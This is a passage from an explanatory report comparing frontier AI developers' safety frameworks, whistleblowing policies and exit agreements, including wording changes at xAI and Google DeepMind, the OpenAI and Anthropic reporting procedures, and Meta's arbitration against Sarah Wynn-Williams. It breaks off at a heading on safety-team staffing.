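The "peer ceiling" is the score an imaginary company would get if it had copied the best available text on every criterion. It combines the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, using the normal weights. On governance, the imaginary company would have G42's external audits (90%), OpenAI's board committee (90%), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (75%) and NVIDIA's provisions on culture (75%), among others.

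Governance has the widest gap between median and ceiling of the four areas, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies have not adopted practices that already exist. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, audit departments and board risk committees, which AI companies could copy, whereas nobody yet has mature methods for analysing the risks of frontier models. Companies outside the leading five earned the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

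### What earned a high or a low score

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA came first with 75%, partly for a commitment to "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, researchers and product managers. The commitment is relevant, but it includes no number, date or responsible person that an outsider could check. NVIDIA's promise of regular drills is easier to verify, because the company could publish when it held them and what it changed afterwards.

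At the other end, Google DeepMind received 10% for how openly it described its governance structure, because it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the company has excellent committees or any at all.

On speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. Anthropic's framework provided for anonymous reports, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also limited the use of non-disparagement clauses. Most of the other companies scored 10% or lower. OpenAI received 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. OpenAI's separate *Raising Concerns Policy* has a section on retaliation, but the researchers scored only the frameworks.

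G42's results warrant some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

### What the scores measure

The study measures whether a framework contains commitments and how fully it describes them, not whether they are wise or whether anyone keeps them. A careful company with a short framework will therefore score lower than one that publishes a long list of promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a gap in the text is itself a failing.

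The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and other conduct. Meta's framework was more explicit about how it models threats and monitors released models, while DeepMind's used more discretionary wording.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced the frameworks that were scored, so their scores describe what the companies promised in 2025. Some of Anthropic's scores would probably hold, because version 3.4 of its framework keeps the protections for staff who report a breach, lets them choose who receives the report, and adds quarterly updates to the board. But its 50% for risk culture was based on security training that version 3.4 omits, and its 50% for leadership commitment was based partly on a pledge not to train or deploy dangerous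 models without adequate safeguards, which the company made conditional in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, but they also predate Anthropic's version 3.4. For safety frameworks, its experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They found that the leading companies' newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes still lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. Although the two assessments use different methods, they agree that the main weakness in governance is that readers often cannot tell who makes decisions or who checks them.

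### How "would" became "may"

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording line by line. xAI's February 2025 draft used "would" for its commitments, while the final August 2025 version uses "may" throughout.

| Subject | xAI, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | A commitment to have them test the safeguards | xAI "may also provide" them with unredacted versions of its publications |
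| Law enforcement | A commitment to notify it "immediately" | "we may notify" |

If a company replaces a promise to notify the police immediately with a statement that it "may" do so, it can choose not to notify them without breaking its word. The new wording lowered xAI's scores for outside checks, emergency procedures and sharing information. In xAI's defence, the February text was a draft, and companies publish drafts expecting to revise them.

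Google DeepMind's wording on updating safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe, changed over three versions of its framework. In version 2.0, of February 2025, the company wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, seven months later, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Version 3.1 drops "if deemed necessary" but keeps "may". It requires the governance function to review material updates, but only once someone has chosen to make them.

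Version 3.0 also replaced the names of the bodies that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function", which remains in 3.1. Version 2.0 had named three, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Without the names, a journalist or employee asking about a model could no longer tell from the framework which council's approval to ask about.

Google DeepMind and xAI may not have weakened their practices when they weakened their frameworks. Google DeepMind's councils may still meet, and xAI may notify the police as quickly as it first proposed. A company may also have learned that an early promise was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues object mainly that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were correcting mistakes or retreating from their commitments. Both companies made these revisions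 before SB 53 took effect, which gave large developers a further reason to prefer "may".

Anthropic explains its revisions more fully. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy with old versions and, for most of the later ones, a copy that marks the changes. Anthropic (2026) also explained the February 2026 rewrite in a long post. The public history shows reductions too, including one in staff access to risk reports. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to read the complete reports, but version 3.4 guarantees this to only 200. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that some of the information is highly sensitive and that the company is growing.

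## What do the published policies on raising concerns promise staff?

Safety frameworks usually devote only a sentence or two to staff who report a breach and leave the procedure to a separate whistleblowing policy. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published such a policy. OpenAI's first version dates from October 2024, and a longer one replaced it in January 2026. Anthropic's policy dates from December 2025 and covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

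To compare the two, suppose an engineer believes that colleagues skipped a required safety test before the company started using a new model internally. No customer has the model yet, so people outside the company have almost no chance of noticing.

### The skipped test at Anthropic

The engineer first has to work out whether skipping the test breaches the Responsible Scaling Policy. If only a team's own rule required the test, the published reporting policy does not apply. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it also has an internal whistleblowing policy for violations of law, company policies and its own standards, but has not published it.

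An engineer who is unsure whether something is a violation can ask informally. Anthropic added this option when it revised the reporting policy in February 2026, and it posted the revision publicly on 24 March. An informal conversation does not count as a report, so an engineer who only mentions the test to a colleague cannot assume that anyone is investigating.

Staff can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff of AI companies who raise concerns, examined the first version of the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It reported that the hotline runs on software from an outside company, NAVEX. The reporter receives a password and can later log in to answer questions anonymously. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists two further channels, an emergency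 alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. The anonymous channel is the one meant for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates the complaint. Under version 3.4 of the framework, the same officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, so the complaint may go to the person who approved the model's internal use. The engineer can send it to another leader instead, and Anthropic guarantees that at least one of the available recipients is an executive who does not report to the officer.

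The rules are less consistent for complaints about the officer. In the December 2025 version, these went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 of the framework, from July 2026, requires at least one recipient to be a board member, but the February revision of the reporting policy does not mention this, so an employee who reads only that policy would not learn of the route to the board.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the reports and findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

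The policy sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, finishing the investigation or telling the engineer the result. SB 53's monthly updates partly make up for this, but only for the staff and subjects the law covers. The lack of a deadline matters in this example because the model is already in use inside the company, and people there may rely on it for weeks before anyone establishes whether the test took place. Anthropic has also redacted some details from the public copy, so outsiders cannot see the complete procedure.

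### The same test at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). They can raise concerns with a manager, the compliance team, human resources or the legal department. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that has run 24 hours a day since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The company says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

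What happens next depends on whether OpenAI treats the report as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern".

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the policy | Breaking a law on AI safety, or intentionally breaking a company policy on it | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, or gaps in testing and launch processes |
| First response | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days | No deadline |
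| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with sufficient information |
| Possible escalation | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
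| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A message when the review has ended |

A skipped test could fall under either heading. If colleagues left it out on purpose, they may have committed misconduct. If they forgot it, or thought the rule did not apply to internal use, the report looks more like a safety concern. The engineer often cannot know which happened, yet this determines whether there is a deadline and a formal inquiry.

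OpenAI specifies that its review of safety concerns "is not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers may end the matter by concluding that the appropriate people made the decision. This makes sense for many safety questions, because whether a safeguard is strong enough is often a matter of judgement, and treating every such disagreement as possible misconduct would make colleagues wary of discussing them. The safety process also has a route to the board committee that can reverse the leadership's decisions. But a process designed for disagreements is poorly suited to questions of fact, such as whether a team ran a test, which an investigator with access to the records could settle.

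In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. The policy grew from three pages to thirteen and at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. When AIWI discussed these recommendations with OpenAI's leadership, they replied that a revision was already under way, so it is hard to tell how much the recommendations influenced the new policy.

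The policy also offers no appeal, so an engineer who is told that the right people made the decision has no further step inside the company. It does not mention the monthly updates to staff who raise concerns or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may provide both in practice, but staff who rely on the policy would not know to expect them.

### How far the protection reaches

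Both companies prohibit retaliation against people who report in good faith. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reduced responsibilities and a pattern of isolating someone, and people need only a reasonable belief, not proof, to report. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion of this kind, nobody who had filed a report could receive a poor review. But the exclusion also means that an engineer whose ratings fall after a report has to show that the manager's feedback was not honest.

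Contractors are in a weaker position than the policy's broad scope suggests. A footnote asks them to report concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, and the employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". So a contractor who finds a fault in their employer's work for OpenAI would first report it to a company that has a commercial reason to keep it quiet.

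Staff may also be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI warns that a company policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies usually employ staff "at will", so they can dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee can sue if a statute protects their report, but otherwise may have only the company's promise to rely on. AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they report internally.

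AIWI supports this advice with research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that staff who use the official channel can still face retaliation, but not that they face a higher risk than staff who go to a regulator. AIWI also reports that about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, had first raised the matter internally. If most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if internal reporting is no riskier.

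### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the open call behind the campaign, distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** the company discloses little more than that a policy exists, perhaps with a contact address and a general ban on retaliation.
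- **Level 1:** the policy itself is public, including who has protection, how investigations work and how long they take.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and what staff think of the process.

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. It argues that employees are often the first to see a danger, that outsiders can find weaknesses in a policy only if they can read it, and that reporting procedures contain no trade secrets. Other industries already go further, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

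The campaign also argues that many staff do not know what their own company offers. A large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed at frontier developers did not know of or understand the internal system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that a report would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". AIWI gives no figures for either, so these accounts show that some staff fear reprisals but not how many. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the whistleblowing process. If so, employees there could reveal an intention to report just by taking the training.

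AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He did not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. AIWI welcomed this as the first such publication without pressure from regulators or a scandal, since OpenAI had published its policy after a public dispute over restrictive agreements with departing staff. That description is fair, but the campaign was itself a form of pressure, and SB 53 took effect two weeks later. The law requires large developers to have an internal reporting process, though not to publish their policy.

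AIWI called the policy "partial" because it leaves other misconduct to documents the public cannot read. In its first analysis, AIWI also noted that Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members but seems to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel. AIWI could not tell how far the policy protects those partners and evaluators, or on what legal basis Anthropic describes internal reports about its framework as protected from retaliation.

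AIWI was most interested in Anthropic's commitment to "measure and verify compliance" with the policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly promised this. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure or whether it would publish the results. If Anthropic published figures on use and outcomes, AIWI would count it as the first AI company at Level 2.

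### What the other companies make public

The remaining seven companies in the index publish either fragments of a policy on raising concerns or nothing. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What the public can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Google's internal whistleblowing policies |
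| Meta | A Code of Conduct, a harassment policy and a link to a reporting line | The Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the code refers to |
| xAI | A statement that staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | The policy |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel | The policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | A Code of Ethics that names a compliance officer and bans retaliation | The detailed whistleblower rules |
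| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No policy found | Any account of how staff can report |

Google's Code of Conduct shows where a Google DeepMind engineer could report the skipped test and states that Google bans retaliation, but the policies on what happens after a report are internal, so outsiders cannot read them. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Google whether its whistleblowing policy was public. Google said it was, pointed to the code, and added that several internal policies also cover the subject. The Institute did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy.

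Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As at Anthropic, the people who receive a complaint might have taken part in the decision it concerns. Meta did not mention an alternative recipient for such cases in its answer.

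### The 29-item scores

The Future of Life Institute also scored the content of the policies on 29 items, each worth 0 to 10 points. Most items come from the international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU Whistleblowing Directive. The Institute added items specific to AI, such as protection for people who report that their company has deceived outside evaluators. A company receives 0 on any item for which no information is available.

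The items form five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group scores, so items in smaller groups count for more. For example, each of the four AI-specific items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels.

| Company | Main evidence | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Quality control | AI-specific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published policy | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
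| Google | Survey answers | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Published policy | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Harassment policy and survey answers | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Survey answers from 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The investigation scores reflect the different deadlines in the two published policies. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and Anthropic received 0 for both.

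All nine companies scored 0 on monitoring for later retaliation, which the Institute defines as active checks for at least 12 months after an investigation ends. OpenAI comes closest, as it may contact the person who raised certain types of concern 30 to 45 days after closing the case. That could reveal hostility from a manager but not a promotion refused at the next annual review.

All the companies also scored 0 on effectiveness statistics, which covers regular measurement of outcomes, delays, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report concerns. Anthropic's score may be somewhat harsh, since the company makes a general promise to monitor its policy, but it has not named any of these measures. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff use a channel at all.

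The number of reports would need careful interpretation, because a company that receives none may have no problems or may have employees who are afraid to report them. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, in which firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer should not be embarrassed to publish a high number.

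### Google's high score without a public policy

Google came within a tenth of a point of first place, although the public cannot read its policy. The Institute deducted points for the lack of public access on only one of the 29 items, accessibility, where Google received 2. For the other items, the Institute relied largely on boxes Google had ticked in a survey. In 2026 Google replied "No changes since last year", so those answers date from 2025.

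Comparing a score based on one company's survey answers with a score based on another's full policy can penalise the company that publishes. One item covers whether a policy protects people who responsibly go to the media after other channels have failed, or when the public is in imminent danger. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most favourable answer on outside disclosure, "broadly protected under all listed conditions". Google still has 10 points on this item, although it also answered that clauses in its agreements limit public disclosure. OpenAI has 5, and its published policy mentions protection for going to the media only in the EU appendix, in limited circumstances. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Anthropic had 10 while its policy was still private. It had 0 in 2026,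 after publishing the policy.

The Institute did not accept every survey answer at face value. Google claimed the most generous timelines, with acknowledgement within 7 days and a final outcome within 90, and a right to go to outside parties if the company misses a deadline. But it scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Although Google reported no changes, 11 of its 29 scores changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions, raising its average from 4.9 to 5.6. Its score for protecting the people who handle reports, for example, went from 0 to 8. Much of the rise in the average is probably due to the scorers reading the same evidence differently.

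The order of the top three companies means little. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy promises it through the Integrity Line. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6. Google scored 10 on each of its four AI-specific items, but the table gives their average as 9. If that average were 10, Google would score 5.8 overall and rank first.

xAI promises staff so much less than these three do that such corrections would not change the comparison. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered violations of law but not breaches of its own safety framework, set no timelines and named no specific forms of retaliation. The policy did protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, so an xAI engineer would not need proof that skipping the test was illegal. But it would not protect an engineer who thought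 that skipping the test broke only xAI's own framework.

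## What may current and former staff say outside the company?

If the engineer reports the skipped safety test internally and nobody acts, the engineer might go to a regulator, an outside safety researcher or a newspaper. Statutes protect some reports to the authorities. Otherwise, the engineer's freedom to speak depends mostly on the employment contract and, after leaving, on any exit agreement.

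### How contract terms silence people together

A confidentiality clause forbids staff to reveal non-public information, such as test results. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality clause can say publicly that the company tests its models too little, but can't publish the test log that would prove it. An engineer who has also signed a non-disparagement clause can't make the criticism either.

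Speaking out can cost staff much more if they hold company shares. Vested equity is the part of a share award that an employee has already earned, usually by staying long enough. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. If the company can cancel vested shares or block their sale, former employees have a reason to stay quiet for as long as they hold them.

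The threat of losing vested equity can keep former staff quiet even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million in vested equity who thinks speaking out carries a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000, while most of the benefit of speaking goes to other people. They may also not know which remarks count as disparagement, so the safest course is to avoid the subject. If the agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract or because there is nothing to criticise.

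### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause. The clause lasted for life, and even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, according to reporting by the news site Vox quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to the company, described the same penalty for people who criticised OpenAI after leaving. Some departing employees had only seven days to sign, which left little time to consult a lawyer.

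Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing the agreement. That put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. It also left him free to tell others about his choice, which he did on the online forum LessWrong. Vox published its first report on the agreements in mid-May 2024.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the provision that allowed it and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox questioned his account and published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant passages.

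Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a stronger accusation after joining Anthropic, a competitor. In a court declaration that Fortune (2025) describes, he said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in OpenAI's practices.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

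Whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's severance, non-disclosure and employment agreements could illegally penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they urged the SEC to enforce its rules against such agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

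A month later, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had asked the company for permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). Employees who believe they need their employer's permission to report to the authorities may never do so.

OpenAI's replies that week differed on one point. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that in a letter to five other senators on 31 July, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones. In Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a spokesperson responding to Grassley said that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", without mentioning the exception. Grassley's staff had not yet received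 the documents they had requested, the article reported, so outsiders had only the company's description of the new terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

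1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
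4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest because it would sometimes protect someone who breaks a confidentiality clause. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee who judges this wrongly could publish something dangerous, but a company left to decide may never admit that its process has failed.

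OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had ways for staff to raise concerns. According to Android Authority, the company cited an anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and company safety leaders. These partly met the second request, but both were OpenAI's own channels, and the signatories had also asked for a route to an independent organisation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that Google declined to comment.

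Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited OpenAI for dropping its non-disparagement terms. But he said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing information, according to *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Financial Gazette. OpenAI's concession covered criticism and equity but left the confidentiality terms in place.

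### Anthropic's renunciation

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It says it never tied them to vested equity, which OpenAI had done. It began removing the terms in June 2024 and publicly renounced them in July.

Some of these agreements had also been secret. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, the Anthropic co-founder was pressed on this point in an online discussion and did not deny that the company had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. He said that everyone was now free to reveal having signed one, and that Anthropic would continue to honour its obligations under mutual agreements. Former staff could therefore disclose a non-disparagement clause, but those who wanted to criticise the company still had to ask to be released from it.

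One of them, Nanda, recounts in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* leaving Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and accepting a cash payment as part of the separation agreement. Nanda had no equity to lose and reports no threat, but wrote, "In hindsight I undervalued my ability to speak freely". Anthropic released Nanda from both the clause and the duty to keep it secret after a request prompted by the online discussion. Nanda had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter, apparently while still under the clause, so the letter's readers could not have known that one of its signatories had such an agreement.

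Anthropic has since written a limit on these clauses into its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer may not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This would have covered Nanda's situation, at least for safety. It does not cover criticism on other subjects, such as pay or the treatment of colleagues, and a former employee may find it hard to separate such criticism from a safety concern if overwork led to a skipped test.

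### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. The company, then called Facebook, fired her in 2017, and that September she signed a severance agreement containing the clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses senior executives of misconduct. Meta staff who work on AI can see from the case how the company treats a former employee who criticises it, although the dispute does not concern AI safety.

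On 12 March 2025, an arbitrator sided with Meta and barred Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir while the case continued, Fortune (2025) reported. The order also forbids her to disparage the company. Her publisher could still promote the book.

PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000-per-speech gag on its own whistleblower* reports that Meta is claiming $50,000 in damages for each breach of the non-disparagement clause in the severance agreement. A British member of parliament instead described the sum as a fine for each breach of the order. Meta is also seeking other damages and any book proceeds from the breaches, and in March 2026 it requested a further sanction of $1,500 per violation.

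Meta says that Wynn-Williams accepted the clause voluntarily when she left and that her book is full of inaccuracies, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*. At a court hearing in August 2026, the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. If people could take the money and ignore the terms, employers would have less reason to offer such settlements.

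Wynn-Williams argues that she signed under duress, alleging that Meta would not reimburse her for more than $300,000 in approved business expenses unless she signed. According to Fortune (2026), she sued in June 2026 and asked a federal court to lift the arbitration order. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, described her as still under the order on 4 December.

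The order has affected more than Wynn-Williams's remarks about the book. In May 2026, she sat silently through an hour-long panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, to avoid any accusation of a breach. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court* takes this account from her court declaration. She has written that under the order, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." As a party to the lawsuit, she has an interest in stressing the harm, but an audience witnessed her silence at the festival.

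The Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta's enforcement of the agreement undermined the company's otherwise reasonable scores for whistleblowing policy. Employees can consider this case when deciding whether to trust a promise of protection.

### What companies reported in 2026

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether any of their agreements contain non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI safety concerns. One of the 29 items in its policy scores is how explicitly a company states that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

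| Company | Answer about its agreements | Score for explicit exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosure but not reports inside the company or to regulators; only mutual non-disparagement agreements remain | 7 |
| Anthropic | No such restrictions (probable attribution) | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No new answer; in 2025 Google said that clauses limit public disclosure | 9 |
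| Meta | Apparently no answer | 0 |
| xAI | Did not take part in 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI's answer can be identified because it mentions the company's mutual agreements. It is harder to tell which company gave the "no restrictions" answer, because the published table's columns run together. It was probably Anthropic, since the answer matches that company's renunciation, while Meta scored 0 for exceptions and is enforcing a non-disparagement clause in arbitration.

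OpenAI did not say how many mutual agreements it has. There may be few, but people who can get the company to make a promise in return for theirs are likely to be senior and may know the most about its decisions.

### What companies may fairly keep secret

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A competitor could copy an unpublished training method, and an attacker could use a detailed description of a safeguard to get around it. Test results on biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Confidentiality also protects the privacy of users' data and colleagues' personnel records. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted the need to protect trade secrets.

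These reasons support confidentiality clauses much better than non-disparagement clauses. An engineer who says that the company releases models too hastily doesn't reveal a training method or help an attacker. The best argument for a non-disparagement clause is that a former employee's account may be unfair and the company may be unable to answer it without revealing private information. A mutual clause can also settle a personal dispute that both sides want to end. But neither argument requires the clause to cover safety concerns or the person to keep it secret.

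### Regulators, evaluators and the public

Staff have the clearest protection when they go to a regulator. OpenAI said in its survey answer that its policy protects disclosures to any national, federal, state or local agency that enforces laws or regulations. An OpenAI engineer who took evidence of a skipped test to California's Attorney General could rely on that policy as well as any statutory protection.

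OpenAI's promise about enforcement agencies doesn't clearly extend to outside safety evaluators. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government but doesn't enforce any law. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Meta 0, and Anthropic and Google 10, for protecting reports about AI risk to outside bodies. However, it scored safety bodies and regulators together, so a 10 doesn't establish that a company protects reports to both. Staff who work with evaluators also share confidential information as part of the job, which can make it unclear whether an answer was authorised or a breach. This issue came up again around OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

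Even if the engineer tells an evaluator, the public may not find out. According to OpenAI's survey answers, evaluators need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, but not of tests they run independently on released models. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include, as Google DeepMind does over its model reports. However, OpenAI quotes METR as saying that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the company's review.

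Staff have the least protection when they speak to the public. The survey question about outside disclosure also covered accredited journalists. OpenAI answered that it "broadly" protects such disclosure, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. An engineer who relied on that answer and gave the test log to a journalist could therefore face a claim for breach of confidence. At Anthropic, the limit on non-disparagement clauses would protect the engineer's public criticism, but it does not permit them to publish the log.

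## What do developers disclose about workload, staffing and contracted data workers?

Developers have released few figures about their safety staff, such as how many people worked on a safety test or how many days they had. The companies can publish these figures, but engineers who leave usually may not. More is known about Anthropic's employees in general, because the company had to describe itself to investors before it sold shares in November 2026. Information about data workers is harder to find, since most work for other companies.

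### Safety teams with names but no numbers

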